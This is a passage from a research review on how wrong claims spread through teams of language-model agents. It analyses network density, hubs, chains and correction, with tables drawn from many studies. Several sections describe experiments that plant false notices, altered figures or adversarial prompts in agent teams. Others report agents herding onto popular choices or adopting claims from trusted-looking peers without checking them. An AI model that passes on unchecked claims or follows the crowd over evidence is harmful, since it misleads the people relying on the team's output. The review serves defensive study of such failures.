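One error in 11 then lasts more than 10 steps, and one in 101 lasts more than 100. The lengths follow a power law with an exponent of 2, even though no task has a critical point and no error affects any other. If tasks with a high r are rarer, with a frequency proportional to 1 − r, the exponent is 3. Venkatesh and Cui report exponents between 2 and 3. Their data may have a different cause, since they also found that claims with more activity attracted still more, but that process also produces a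 heavy tail without any stored load.

In a sandpile, by contrast, the branching ratio would return to about one after a designer added or removed links, and suppressing small cascades would make later ones larger. The difference matters because people already use the sandpile idea in practice. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026), a proposal for governing companies' agents, derives its case for monitoring cascades from self-organised criticality. Monitoring makes sense whatever the mechanism, but an operator who took the analogy literally might let small errors spread to release pressure, even though copied claims don't build up pressure.

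### How many neighbours does it take?

If errors spread as copies, the effect of extra links depends on what makes an agent accept a copy. If one neighbour is enough, simple contagion applies and every link adds risk. If agents respond to the share of their neighbours who agree, Watts's threshold model applies, and a middle number of links is the most dangerous. Agents might instead need a fixed number of neighbours to endorse the error, and more links make that number easier to reach.

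Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, directly measured how a model's decision to share a post depends on how many of its contacts support it. They told a small open model, Mistral 7B, to act as a social media user who wants to maximise engagement. They then showed it a political post, told it how many of its contacts (the accounts it followed) supported the post, and asked whether it would share the post, yes or no. They repeated the question 200 times for each combination of number of supporters and number of contacts, with up to 155 contacts.

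The number of supporters the agent needed before it was more likely than not to share a post rose with its number of contacts, but much more slowly. With 20 contacts, it needed about six or seven supporters. With 152 contacts, it needed roughly 12 to 18. When 2 of its 10 contacts were supporters, the agent shared the post at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 were supporters, which is the same share, it did so between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post.

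For agents with few contacts, the content of the post mattered most. The table gives the chance that an agent shares a post when one of its three contacts has shared it. It also gives the fraction of agents that must start with the post for it to reach half of a random network, as Baumann and Starnini calculated from the measured answers.

| Post | Chance of sharing with 1 supporter among 3 contacts | Starting share needed, average of 2 contacts | Starting share needed, average of 5 contacts |
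|---|---|---|---|
| Migration must be limited | 20% | 21% | 10% |
| Migration must be stopped | 2% | more than 30% | 21% |
| The police should be defunded | 23% | 19% | 14% |
| Everybody should have the right to own a gun | 82% | 2% | 6% |

Extra contacts made it easier for the first three posts to take over, because agents needed several supporters and were more likely to have them. They made it harder for the post on guns. In the sparse network, a single supporter was often enough because it made up a third or half of an agent's contacts, but one supporter among five contacts had less influence. The model and prompt were the same in both cases, and only the sentence that the agents were passing on differed.

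Baumann and Starnini also ran full simulations with 1,000 agents, and the measured answers predicted the cascades closely. The close match is not very surprising, because the agents had no memory and saw only the post and the two numbers. Predictions that used one average answer for all agents, regardless of how many contacts each had, were often badly wrong.

In these simulations, an agent that declined to share a post got another chance whenever one more contact shared it. Repeated chances can make a cautious agent behave like an easily infected one. If an agent has a 20% chance of sharing the post at each of three exposures, it has about a 49% chance of sharing it at some point (1 − 0.8³). A pipeline that reopens the same question every round is therefore more tightly coupled than one with the same links and a single pass.

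Instructions can also change the rule. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) asked two small models whether they accepted a forecast of the next day's temperature in Boston, after telling them how many of their ten peers had accepted it. With an ordinary persona, the chance of acceptance stayed low at first, then climbed steeply as more peers agreed. For a plausible forecast, the tipping point was 3 peers if they were experts and more than 9 if they were unreliable. An agent told to be trusting accepted the forecast once a single peer had, while one told to be sceptical never accepted it, even when all ten had. Writing "trust your colleagues" or "verify everything" in a prompt may therefore affect whether an error spreads like an infection or doesn't spread at all.

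Banerjee and Moghaddas then placed 30 agents in networks. At the same density, the forecast reached 67% of agents on average when neighbours tended to share neighbours, and 43% when links were random. This fits a rule that requires several supporters, because agents in a close group hear it from more than one neighbour. But the simulation converted each agent's share of believing neighbours into a number out of ten, so it assumed that only the share matters. The answers Baumann and Starnini collected suggest that this assumption can be wrong.

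Banerjee and Moghaddas's agents could also drop a belief. When the researchers added permanent believers until every agent agreed and then removed them, the consensus stayed. Simple contagion assumes a fixed correction rate, δ, but here agents surrounded by believers hardly ever dropped the belief. In a team that behaves this way, a wrong claim would be much easier to stop early than to remove once it had spread.

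More capable models also follow popularity, though less strongly. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) repeated a well-known experiment on music charts with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each agent in turn chose four of 48 unfamiliar songs, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some agents saw nothing about earlier choices. Others saw how many recommendations each song had received, and some groups also saw the most popular songs listed first. Each setting with visible counts ran eight times per model, with 720 agents each time.

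Visible counts pulled every model's recommendations away from what its agents chose on their own. With counts alone, the shift was on average about nine times as large as among people in the original experiment, and with the ordered list it was four times as large. The same songs also did well in one run and badly in another. In all 13 models, with the ordered list, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to independent agents did. Among people, later choices moved back towards the songs' independent appeal in 15 of 16 groups, but the models' later choices did not reliably do so. The comparison is rough because the people listened to different songs and downloaded them rather than recommending them.

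Models with higher scores on a general capability index followed the crowd less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level with the ordered list, so the small models in the other two studies may be a poor guide to current agents. But Hashemi and colleagues used a matter of taste, in which no agent could look up the right answer. Their agents also all saw one public tally, so the study didn't measure how many neighbours it takes to sway an agent. It does show that a shared scoreboard couples every agent to every other even if none of them exchange messages, a danger that a map of links would miss.

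The evidence so far supports a mix of infection and majority pressure. In the experiment by Niu and colleagues, a single neighbour's report was enough to spread a claim, as in infection, but only when it had the higher reliability score. When agents knew only how many others supported a claim, the pressure to agree usually grew with that number. Neither pattern produces the linked sandpile's curve, in which large cascades are rarest at moderate levels of linking, because agents keep the claims they pass on, while sandpile sites lose the grains they pass on.

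The rule is hardest to guess for small pipelines. In a team of six, no agent has more than five neighbours, and with so few contacts the chance that an agent adopted a claim that only one neighbour supported ranged from almost zero to near certainty. The rule can be measured for teams this small with 3,000 short queries per claim, since one to five neighbours, with at least one in agreement, make 15 combinations, and each would be tested 200 times. The prompts would have to contain what the agents really see, including their neighbours' reasoning, which none of these three experiments supplied.

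## How far does one wrong claim spread as links are added?

In most of the small teams researchers have tested, a wrong claim planted with one agent reached nearly every other agent, whether the team was arranged as a chain, a star or a mesh. Adding links mainly made the claim spread faster. Where the claim started, how readily agents accepted it and how long it went uncorrected often mattered more than the number of links. None of these experiments found that a wrong claim spreads least at an intermediate number of links.

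### A false notice in six frameworks

Xie and colleagues tested six popular frameworks for building teams of agents. They added a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source to one agent's standing instructions and counted how many agents adopted it.

| Framework | Wiring | Agents | Average share that adopted the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Chain | 4 | 89.2% |
| MetaGPT | Chain | 4 | 100% |
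| LangGraph | Star | 4 | 100% |
| CrewAI | Star | 4 | 100% |
| AutoGen | Mesh | 3 | 100% |
| CAMEL | Mesh | 3 | 100% |

When the notice reached each agent depended on how the agents were connected. In the chains it advanced one agent at a time, in the stars it reached the workers once the central agent had repeated it, and in the meshes it reached everyone within three message steps. Some teams had a reviewer, but that did not reliably stop the notice.

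These results can't rank the wirings, because five of the six teams reached the maximum and the meshes had fewer agents. The test was also harsh, because the notice was in the first agent's own instructions, which models are trained to follow. An ordinary error, such as a miscalculated figure that another agent could check, might well spread less.

### What the fitted rates imply

The estimates of β and δ come from a separate test, in which Xie and colleagues gave one of five agents a meaningless codeword and let the team run for five rounds. They ran 20 trials for each wiring and counted an agent as a carrier once its output contained the exact codeword.

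| Wiring of the five agents | β | δ | Share carrying the codeword at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Chain with some links back | 0.85 | 0.02 | 82% |
| Two-way star | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
| Full mesh | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

In simple contagion, an error grows at first if βρ(A) > δ. With the mesh's rates, this happens whenever ρ(A) is above 0.025 / 0.37 ≈ 0.07. Two agents with a two-way link have a ρ(A) of 1, and larger connected two-way networks have more. With two-way links, a designer can therefore get below the threshold only by cutting the team into isolated agents. Better correction alone would not be enough for the full mesh, because its ρ(A) is 4 and δ, a probability, would have to exceed 0.37 × 4 = 1.48. Even if every agent dropped the claim after each round, each would soon pick it up again from the others.

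Removing links slows the spread of a wrong claim, which can be almost as good as stopping it when the job is short. Suppose one agent holds the claim, β stays at 0.37 and no agent corrects it. In the full mesh, all five agents hold the claim after an average of 2.9 rounds. If the agents form a two-way line and the claim starts at one end, each step takes an average of 1 / 0.37 = 2.7 rounds, so the claim takes an average of 10.8 rounds to reach the other end. After five rounds, an average of about 2.8 agents would hold the claim in the line, compared with nearly five in the mesh.

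But Xie and colleagues fitted β separately for each wiring, and β probably would not stay at 0.37 on a line. At the chain's value of 0.92, the line would need only 4.3 rounds. The fitted rates also imply that one carrier passes the codeword to an average of 0.92 agents per round in the chain and 4 × 0.37 = 1.48 in the mesh, so four times as many listeners give only 1.6 times as many new carriers. This comparison is rough because a codeword has no meaning that an agent could doubt, and because the fitted model starts all five agents at the same average probability instead of with one certain carrier.

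The simulations by Niu and colleagues are more informative about large cascades, meaning those in which an error took hold in at least seven of the 32 agents. Each setting was run 500 times. When every link was equally strong and exposed agents adopted the error one time in three, large cascades occurred in 4.6% of runs with 16 neighbours per agent and 19.6% with 30. When exposed agents adopted it two times in three, the share rose from 26.6% to 58.4%. Large cascades became more common as links were added, with no intermediate number of neighbours at which they were rarest. Density had a weaker effect when each agent had a fixed amount of communication to divide among its neighbours. At the higher adoption rate, large cascades then occurred in 16% to 28% of runs.

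The simulations also show that, in a team of this size, being above or below the threshold guarantees little about how far a wrong claim will spread. At the lower adoption rate, the branching ratio with 16 neighbours was 0.64, below the threshold of 1, yet the claim still reached seven agents in about one run in 22. With 30 neighbours the ratio was 1.20, but four in five runs failed to reach seven agents.

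### Pipelines without loops

The growth threshold does not show how far a claim will spread along a one-way chain. Because ρ(A) is zero there, the formula predicts that the codeword will fade, yet 92% of the agents ended up carrying it. A one-way chain has no loop to cause repeated growth, so a claim's reach depends on the length of the path and the chance that each agent accepts it.

If each agent reads only its predecessor's output, and reads it once, the probability that a wrong claim reaches the last agent is the product of the acceptance probabilities at each step. A chain of six agents has five steps, so the claim gets through about 66% of the time (0.92^5) if each agent accepts it with probability 0.92, and about 3% of the time if that probability is 0.5. A long chain therefore offers little protection unless its agents are fairly sceptical.

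If each of the six agents instead reads all the earlier outputs, as the agents did in the LangChain team, the number of links rises from 5 to 15, but there are still no loops, so ρ(A) is still zero. If every agent that repeats the claim gives each later agent an independent 50% chance of adopting it, the last agent adopts it 88% of the time instead of 3%. The threshold doesn't reflect this increase because ρ(A) hasn't changed.

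That calculation assumes that the earlier outputs only repeat the error. An extra route can also carry evidence against the error, or evidence lost in another handoff. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) compared teams with and without such a route when messages failed. The route helped when it carried the missing evidence. It made a difference of at most 0.5% when the fault came at the request stage, before the route had received any evidence.

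Long chains also weaken true findings. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) proves that a signal relayed through L lossy steps, with no new evidence added along the way, shrinks to γ^L of its original strength, where γ is the reliability of each step. With γ = 0.9, 59% remains after five steps. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) found such losses in all six models it tested. In its simulated world, a chain of eight agents, each briefed with a short account from the one before, got only as far as a single agent did in about four lives.

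### Do longer chains always compound errors?

A planted error can disappear along a chain even when nothing checks for it. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, built a chain of four agents that answered questions about company filings: a researcher, an analyst, a writer and a reviewer. They altered 346 figures in the researcher's output, for example by shifting dollar amounts by 15 to 40%. With no checks between the agents, 92% of the altered figures were still present after the analyst, 66% after the writer and 61% after the reviewer.

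A wrong figure can disappear while claims based on it remain. In an example from Singh and Pawar, the researcher reports costs of $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The analyst turns this into an 8.3% rise, and the writer attributes the rise to supply-chain disruptions. The reviewer, who has no source documents, finds the argument consistent and approves it. Counting only the wrong figures that survive would therefore understate the harm.

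*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) tracked errors that the agents made themselves. The researchers ran 250 chains of two agents and 250 of three on ten topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each agent read the original prompt and all the earlier answers, then wrote a new version. The researchers split each answer into single claims and scored the answer from 0 to 1, where a higher score meant more unsupported content. The average score fell from 0.413 to 0.345 in the two-agent chains and from 0.422 to 0.272 in the three-agent chains.

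| What happened to a claim at the next agent | Share |
|---|---|
| The agent corrected it | 35.2% |
| The error stayed | 21.3% |
| The error became weaker | 19.4% |
| The agent deleted the claim | 11.4% |
| The error became worse | 7.3% |
| The agent spoiled or removed a true claim | 3.8% |
| The meaning changed in another way | 1.6% |

Some of the improvement came from deleting doubtful claims, which lowers the score without replacing them with correct ones. Factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769 over the three-agent chains.

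The score may also have fallen because each position had its own model. The averages in *Hallucination Cascade* imply that in the main runs GPT-5.3 always wrote first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third. For instance, LLaMA's overall average matches the average for third agents to six decimal places. Jamshidi and colleagues also tested all six orders. Chains that ended with GPT-5.3 finished at 0.326 and 0.338, well below the 0.418 that the same model averaged when it wrote first, so reading earlier answers probably did help. Chains that ended with LLaMA finished lower still, at 0.263 and 0.271, so the choice of last model mattered too.

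The design also included chains of five and seven agents, meant to show whether errors level off or rebound, but Jamshidi and colleagues report results only for two and three. Their equations do suggest when a longer chain would help. In the simplest version, the score of each answer is

h_i = α × h_(i−1) + b,

where α is the share of the previous agent's error that carries over and b is the error that enters afresh at each step. If α is below one, the score settles at b / (1 − α). With α = 0.6 and b = 0.1, for example, that level is 0.25. A first draft at 0.42 improves to 0.35 and then 0.31, while a first draft at 0.10 gets worse, going to 0.16 and then 0.20. The same chain can therefore shrink errors or compound them, depending on how good the first draft is. A rebound can't happen in this version, since the score always moves towards the same level. It would require later agents that correct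 less, or add more errors, than the earlier ones.

This may explain why *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found the opposite pattern. In its experiments, models repeatedly translated or rephrased a text, and longer chains distorted it more. Rewriting an accurate text is more likely to add errors than remove them. The agents in *Hallucination Cascade* began with flawed drafts on well-known topics, so later models could often correct them using what they had learned in training.

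Agents' instructions also affect how far a wrong claim spreads. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) re-examined an experiment in which 15 agents passed a message down a line, and attributed how well the message survived to a prompt that told them to transmit it "as accurately as possible". An agent told to copy faithfully will preserve a wrong figure as carefully as a right one. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026) reports that accurate copying at each step matters more in such relays than the quality of the writing.

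### Errors that start at the hub

In a star, how far a wrong claim spreads can depend heavily on where it starts. When Xie and colleagues planted the notice with the central agent, it infected 100% of the team in both LangGraph and CrewAI. When they planted it with a worker, the infection rate was 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI.

The fitted β for the star would not have predicted this gap. If the central agent had a 67% chance per round of adopting a worker's claim, it would almost certainly adopt the claim within three rounds (1 − 0.33³ ≈ 96%) and then pass it on to everyone. The comparison is loose because the codeword test and the notice test differ in content, but it suggests that one β for all links is too simple. Workers follow a supervisor's directions, whereas a supervisor chooses which worker to call and what to do with the result. A star can therefore contain an error or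 broadcast it with the same five links, and a designer who wants to protect the star should start with the centre.

Hubs also help claims spread in larger networks. Baumann and Starnini measured what share of agents had to start with a post for it to reach half of the network. Depending on the post, the share was 6% to 15% in a network with hubs and 6% to 21% in a random network with a similar average number of contacts.

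The largest study of position and density concerns conventions, which are neither true nor false. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026), Passaro, Flint and colleagues simulated groups of 1,000 to 100,000 agents. At each meeting, two neighbours each propose one of two words, and both gain points if the words match. Each agent remembers its last five meetings. To make such large groups practical, the researchers drew each choice from probabilities that earlier work had extracted from four models, instead of querying a model at every meeting.

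They then took groups of 10,000 agents that had settled on one word and replaced some members with agents that always used the other word. The table shows the median share of these committed agents needed to overturn the convention in at least half of the runs.

| Position of the committed agents | Network with large hubs | Network with few hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Best-connected agents | 3% | 6% |
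| Random agents | 16% | 13% |
| Least-connected agents | 35% | 15% |

The best-connected agents, or hubs, had an advantage in every condition tested. Much of it appears to come from taking part in many more meetings. While agreement was forming, hubs reached a high rate of successful meetings somewhat earlier than other agents, and they kept this lead when Passaro and colleagues reshuffled everyone's neighbours before each meeting. In a pipeline, an agent that writes to a shared document that all the others read may have a hub's influence even if the wiring diagram shows it as an ordinary worker.

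Density mainly affected speed. For three of the four models, groups agreed faster when agents had more neighbours, but extra neighbours helped most when agents had few. With QwQ-32B, groups in which each agent had four neighbours took between 1.3 and 12.2 times as long to agree as a fully connected group, depending on the pair of words. With 16 neighbours they took at most 1.8 times as long, and with 256 at most 1.05 times. Removing three quarters of the links from a very dense network might therefore barely slow agreement.

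Llama 3.1 70B was the exception, as its sparse groups agreed faster than its dense ones on some pairs of words. When agents chose between "young" and "old", fully connected groups of 1,000 or more never agreed, while groups in which each agent had four fixed neighbours always did. Reshuffling the neighbours removed the effect, so agreement depended on agents keeping the same neighbours.

Denser networks could also make a settled convention harder to overturn. With committed agents in random positions, they had to make up 13% of the group to displace Phi-4's preferred word when each agent had four neighbours, and 29% when every agent was connected to every other. For GPT-4o the shares were 12% and 17%, but for Llama the share fell from 31% to 24%. If wrong claims behave like these words, a dense team of Phi-4 agents would resist a few agents pushing an error, but would be equally resistant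 to correction once it had agreed on one. This is a big assumption, because an agent can check a claim against evidence but not a naming convention.

### The cost of a late correction

Xie and colleagues also varied when a correction arrived in a team that wrote software. On average, 1.0 rounds of work already contained the error when the correction came at step 2, compared with 2.9 rounds at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6. These numbers measure how much work the team would have to review, not whether the correction succeeded. In the six-agent report, correcting a market figure right after the search means changing one line, while correcting it after the writer has finished may mean rewriting the argument.

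Errors also become harder to recognise as they move down the chain. Singh and Pawar gave GPT-4o each agent's output without the source documents and asked it to look for suspicious claims. It flagged 72% of the altered figures in the researcher's output, 60% in the analyst's, 53% in the writer's and 51% in the reviewer's. A wrong cost figure may look odd in a list of numbers, but less so once it appears alongside an explanation. The timing of checks therefore matters even in a linear chain.

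Xie and colleagues designed a safeguard that acts early and leaves the links alone. It sits between the agents and handles each message in four steps:

1. It splits the message into single claims and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed.
2. It lets through claims that follow from the record and blocks those that contradict it.
3. It either labels the remaining claims as uncertain or checks them against outside evidence, depending on the setting.
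4. If it has blocked a claim, it returns the message to the sender with the conflicting evidence and asks for a rewrite.

The most lenient setting checks none of the uncertain claims, the middle one checks only those from hubs, and the strictest checks all of them. The researchers planted one false claim per run in three frameworks, sometimes stating it plainly and sometimes presenting it as a company rule or a security warning.

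| Method | Runs whose final output avoided the false claim | Tokens per usable, correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 12,749 |
| Safeguard, no outside checks | 89% | 21,227 |
| Safeguard, checks on hubs | 93% | 30,844 |
| Safeguard, checks on everyone | 94% | 57,610 |

Checking only the hubs protected nearly as well as checking every agent and used about half the tokens, which fits the gap between central agents and workers. But the safeguard provided most of its benefit even without outside checks. It did need the power to block false claims or send them back. When Xie and colleagues let it only detect them, 3% of runs avoided the planted claim, compared with 2% with no safeguard.

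The safeguard worked by lowering β. In a four-agent AutoGen mesh, the fitted β fell from 0.26 to 0.05, and the share of agents holding the false claim at the end fell from 76% to 17% on the lowest-overhead setting and 8% on the strictest. With ρ(A) = 3 and a fitted δ of zero, the mesh was still above the growth threshold. But at β = 0.05, a claim takes 20 rounds on average to cross a link, and the team finished long before the error could reach every agent.

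## Is there a middle density at which language-model agents do best?

Language-model agents are sometimes most accurate at a middle density, but the best density changes with the task, the model and the number of rounds. In the experiment that most strongly supports a middle density, that density gave the most right answers, but planted errors changed the final answer less often in sparser teams. Newer experiments that changed which agents talk to each other mostly found little effect on accuracy.

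### From a full mesh to a chain

In *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave six GPT-3.5 agents multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge. The agents answered in a fixed order, and each could read the answers of the earlier agents linked to it. The densest team had all 15 possible one-way links, and the sparsest was a chain with five. The researchers created the densities in between by removing links at random.

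For each wiring, the researchers collected 500 questions that the team had answered correctly and 500 that it had answered wrongly. In the first set, they made one agent give a wrong answer and checked whether the team's final answer became wrong too. In the second, they gave one agent the right answer and checked whether the final answer became right.

Planted errors and planted right answers both had the most influence in the full mesh. On Shen and colleagues' measure, a planted error had up to 19% less effect in the chain than in the mesh, and a planted right answer had 10.5% more effect in the mesh than in the chain. With nothing planted, accuracy was highest at a density between the two. Shen and colleagues attribute this to moderately sparse teams passing on most good answers while still holding back many bad ones.

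A team that only wanted to keep one agent's mistake out of the final answer would choose the chain and give up some accuracy. The experiment also provides little evidence about large cascades, because it recorded whether the final answer changed, not how many agents adopted the error.

### A weighting that hides most of the difference

The gap between mesh and chain is much larger than 19% and 10.5% suggest. Shen and colleagues scored each wiring with

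(1/N) × (sum over agents of flip_i / √d_i),

where N is the number of agents, d_i is the number of links agent i has, and flip_i is 1 if changing that agent's output made a right final answer wrong or a wrong one right. They divided by √d_i because well-connected agents naturally have more influence. But the number of links is exactly what the experiment varied, so the division removes part of the effect under study.

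In the mesh, every agent has five links and a weight of 1/√5 ≈ 0.447. In the chain, the two end agents have a weight of 1 and the other four have a weight of 1/√2 ≈ 0.707, for an average of 0.805. Suppose a planted error changes the final answer 40% of the time in the mesh. The mesh's score is then 0.4 × 0.447 ≈ 0.179. The chain's score is 19% lower, or 0.145, so the error changes the answer there 0.145 / 0.805 = 18% of the time. The error is therefore about 2.2 times as likely to change the answer in the mesh. The same calculation for planted right answers gives a ratio of about 2.0.

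These ratios assume that every position in the chain has equal influence. The ratio for errors would be about 2.8 if only the end agents could change the answer, and just under 2 if only the middle agents could. Under any of these assumptions, fully connecting the agents roughly doubles a single agent's influence, whether that influence helps or hurts.

Right and wrong answers can both spread more as density rises without accuracy peaking in the middle. In a hypothetical case, 20% of lone right answers get through in the chain, 36% at a middle density and 40% in the mesh. If the figures for lone wrong answers are 18%, 24% and 40%, the differences are 2, 12 and 0 points, and the middle density does best. If they are 18%, 38% and 40% instead, the difference at the middle density is -2 points, the worst of the three. The result depends on whether right answers start to spread at a lower density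 than wrong ones. They apparently did for GPT-3.5 on MMLU, but the order may differ elsewhere.

### The same comparison with GPT-4o

Shen and colleagues also tested teams of four to six GPT-4o agents on six sets of questions covering general knowledge, maths and programming.

| Arrangement | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One agent, plain prompt | 80.8% |
| Complete graph | 82.2% |
| Tree | 83.4% |
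| Chain | 84.5% |
| Random graph | 85.3% |
| Debate | 87.5% |
| Graph designed for each question | 91.4% |

The random graph, which is moderately sparse, beat both the chain and the complete graph. This fits the earlier peak, although its lead over the chain was under one point. In a debate, every agent reads what all the others wrote in the previous round, so *Enhancing Multi-Agent Communication through Attention Steering with Context Relevance* (2026) treats debate as full connection spread over time. Debate beat the random graph on all six sets, which fits the peak badly.

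The schedule may explain why two fully connected arrangements scored more than five points apart. Agents in the complete graph speak in turn, so all but the first read another agent's answer before giving their own, while debaters all answer once before reading anyone else's.

The best result came from a program that designs a graph for each question. It combines a component that works on the chain and is meant to hold back errors with one that works on the full mesh and is meant to spread good answers. Removing the full-mesh component lowered scores by an average of 3.6 points across three of the sets, and removing the chain component lowered them by 1.8. Spreading good answers therefore seems to have mattered more than holding back errors for these questions.

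Another test seems to conflict with the claim that sparse teams resist errors. When Shen and colleagues gave one agent an adversarial prompt, simple structures such as chains and trees lost up to 11.8% of their accuracy. Chataigner and colleagues also found that planted bias swayed chains and rings most easily. A bad message has fewer routes through a chain, but the agents downstream have no other source to check it against.

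### A lower and an upper limit on neighbours

Niu and colleagues calculated a range of acceptable densities for 32 agents from two separate limits. The minimum is set by how many neighbours an agent needs to be accurate enough, and the maximum by how many it can have before an error starts to multiply.

For accuracy, they assume that each agent takes a majority vote among its own answer and those of its d neighbours. All d + 1 answers are independent, each is right with probability p, and a coin toss settles ties. The agent is right with probability

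Q(d) = P(more than half are right) + ½ × P(exactly half are right).

With p = 0.65 and two neighbours, this is 0.65³ + 3 × 0.65² × 0.35 ≈ 0.718. More neighbours help, but by less and less:

| Neighbours (d) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 14 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being right | 65.0% | 71.8% | 76.5% | 82.8% | 85.1% | 88.7% | 90.1% |

An odd number of neighbours is no better than the even number below it, because the extra vote only creates ties. Fifteen neighbours therefore give the same 88.7% as 14, and an agent needs 16 to reach a target of 90%.

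The upper limit comes from the branching ratio. Suppose an agent that holds an error exposes each neighbour to it τ times on average before dropping it, and an exposed agent adopts it with probability q, which Niu and colleagues call susceptibility. Each neighbour then adds qτ new carriers on average, and d neighbours add qτd. This stays below one as long as

d < 1 / (qτ).

Niu and colleagues set τ = 0.12 for a team of 32 agents, in which nobody can have more than 31 neighbours.

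| Susceptibility (q) | Upper limit, 1 / (qτ) | Numbers of neighbours that meet both conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 50 | 16 to 31 |
| 1/3 | 25 | 16 to 24 |
| 2/3 | 12.5 | none |

The range closes once q reaches 1 / (0.12 × 16) ≈ 0.52, and giving agents different numbers of links can't reopen it. In such a network, the spectral radius ρ(A) replaces d, and ρ(A) is never smaller than the average number of links. Even the least connected agent needs 16 neighbours to reach the target, so ρ(A) can't fall below 16. The safest network that meets the target therefore gives every agent exactly 16 neighbours. Extra links for a few agents would raise the risk of spread without helping the least connected ones.

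Better agents or a lower accuracy target can make some densities acceptable again. If 85% were good enough, 10 neighbours would be enough, and 10 to 12 would meet both conditions even at a susceptibility of 2/3. If each agent were right 80% of the time instead of 65%, four neighbours would be enough to reach 90%. A team with no acceptable density may therefore gain more from improving its agents than from changing how they are connected.

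For a team of six, neither limit is much help in choosing a density. Each agent has at most five neighbours, so agents that are right 65% of the time can reach at most 76.5% accuracy, well short of 90%, however they are connected. Even a full mesh stays below the upper limit, with a branching ratio of only 0.4 at τ = 0.12 and a susceptibility of 2/3.

The calculation also treats accuracy and spread separately, so neighbours' votes make an agent more accurate but do not help a misled agent recover. If they did, extra links would speed up correction as well as spread, and the upper limit could rise or disappear. The lower limit is probably too low, because agents built on the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so their votes are not independent.

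### When links share a fixed budget

The upper limit assumes that an agent puts as much into each link however many it has. Suppose instead that each agent can expose others to its claim 1.8 times in total before dropping it, and divides this equally among its neighbours. With six neighbours, each receives 0.3 exposures. With 18, each receives 0.1. At a susceptibility of 1/3, the expected number of new carriers is

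6 × 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.6, or 18 × 0.1 × 1/3 = 0.6.

The number of neighbours cancels out because each carrier produces the same total exposure, however unevenly the links are arranged. Niu and colleagues prove that this holds for any network in which every agent sends to at least one other, provided that all agents are equally easy to convince.

Their example then has no middle range. At a susceptibility of 1/3, the ratio is 0.6 at every density, so any number of neighbours from 16 to 31 meets both conditions, and the full mesh gives the most accurate votes. At a susceptibility of 2/3, the ratio is 1.2 at every density, so no number of neighbours meets both.

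The right assumption depends on how messages travel. When an agent writes to a shared log, each additional reader gets the full message without reducing what the others receive, which is close to a fixed amount per link. An agent that can hold only a few conversations has something like a fixed budget. The adoption rates that Xie and colleagues fitted lie in between, since agents in a mesh were less ready to adopt a claim from any one neighbour, but the number of listeners still mattered.

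### What the grok-4.3 experiment could show

In Niu and colleagues' experiment with six copies of grok-4.3, the average number of neighbours that directly adopted the planted claim rose each time the agents were given more neighbours. It was 0.667 on the ring, where each agent had two neighbours, 1.333 with four neighbours each, and 1.667 in the full mesh, where each had five. The researchers followed 12 of the 36 tasks until the claim stopped spreading. In those tasks, the claim's final reach grew between two neighbours and four, then levelled off.

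Going from two neighbours to four raised direct adoption in 24 of the 36 tasks, and going from four to five raised it in 12. Neither step lowered it in any task. Niu and colleagues conclude that the experiment provides "no evidence for a smooth density response or an interior empirical optimum".

The design made any other outcome very unlikely. Agents followed whichever source had the higher reliability score, so only two of the six could be persuaded. In a third of the tasks, one of these two started the claim, which left one agent to persuade. In the rest, there were two, so the average was 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 2 = 1.67. In the full mesh, the claim reached all of them at once. An agent with four neighbours reaches four fifths of the others at once, which gives 1.33, and an agent on the ring reaches two fifths, which gives 0.67. The measured averages match these numbers exactly. The final reach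 levelled off because every agent that could be persuaded already had been.

Each agent also answered only once, and agents that kept the right answer sent nothing to the others, so extra links could not spread corrections. The experiment confirms that more links expose more agents to errors, but it could not have detected a density at which corrections outweigh those errors. Niu and colleagues call for a study that measures ordinary accuracy and the spread of planted errors in the same workflow.

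### Ideas that dense discussion loses

Agents that talk a lot may also settle on one idea before they have considered many. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, using teams that discussed a topic and wrote a research proposal. Each setting produced 1,000 proposals on 20 topics. The researchers measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct ideas a collection contains.

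Larger teams added little variety. The score per agent fell from 1.03 with three agents to 0.47 with seven, so the whole team's score rose only from about 3.1 to 3.3. In a separate comparison, teams of experts from different fields scored only 4.65 for variety, while teams of junior researchers scored 8.08. A language model rated the experts' proposals somewhat higher for quality, at 8.50 out of 10 against 7.88.

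Chen and colleagues then compared three ways of organising the discussion. In the standard one, agents talked together from the start. In the second, they wrote down ideas alone before discussing them, which gave the most varied ideas early on. In the third, they split into subgroups, which made variety rebound midway and led to more serious criticism in the later rounds.

This supports protecting agents' independence early in a job, but it doesn't locate a best density, because Chen and colleagues changed the order and grouping of conversations rather than adding links step by step. The benefit depended on the model. With o1-mini, a reasoning model, subgroups appeared to reduce variety, though the agents' assigned personas differed between some teams.

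Variety isn't always useful. Chen and colleagues note that low variety is appropriate for questions with a settled answer, as in physics, and that forcing more variety may lead agents to invent things. In the market report, it would help if four searchers looked in different places, but not if they returned four different figures for last year's sales.

### Tests that change who talks to whom

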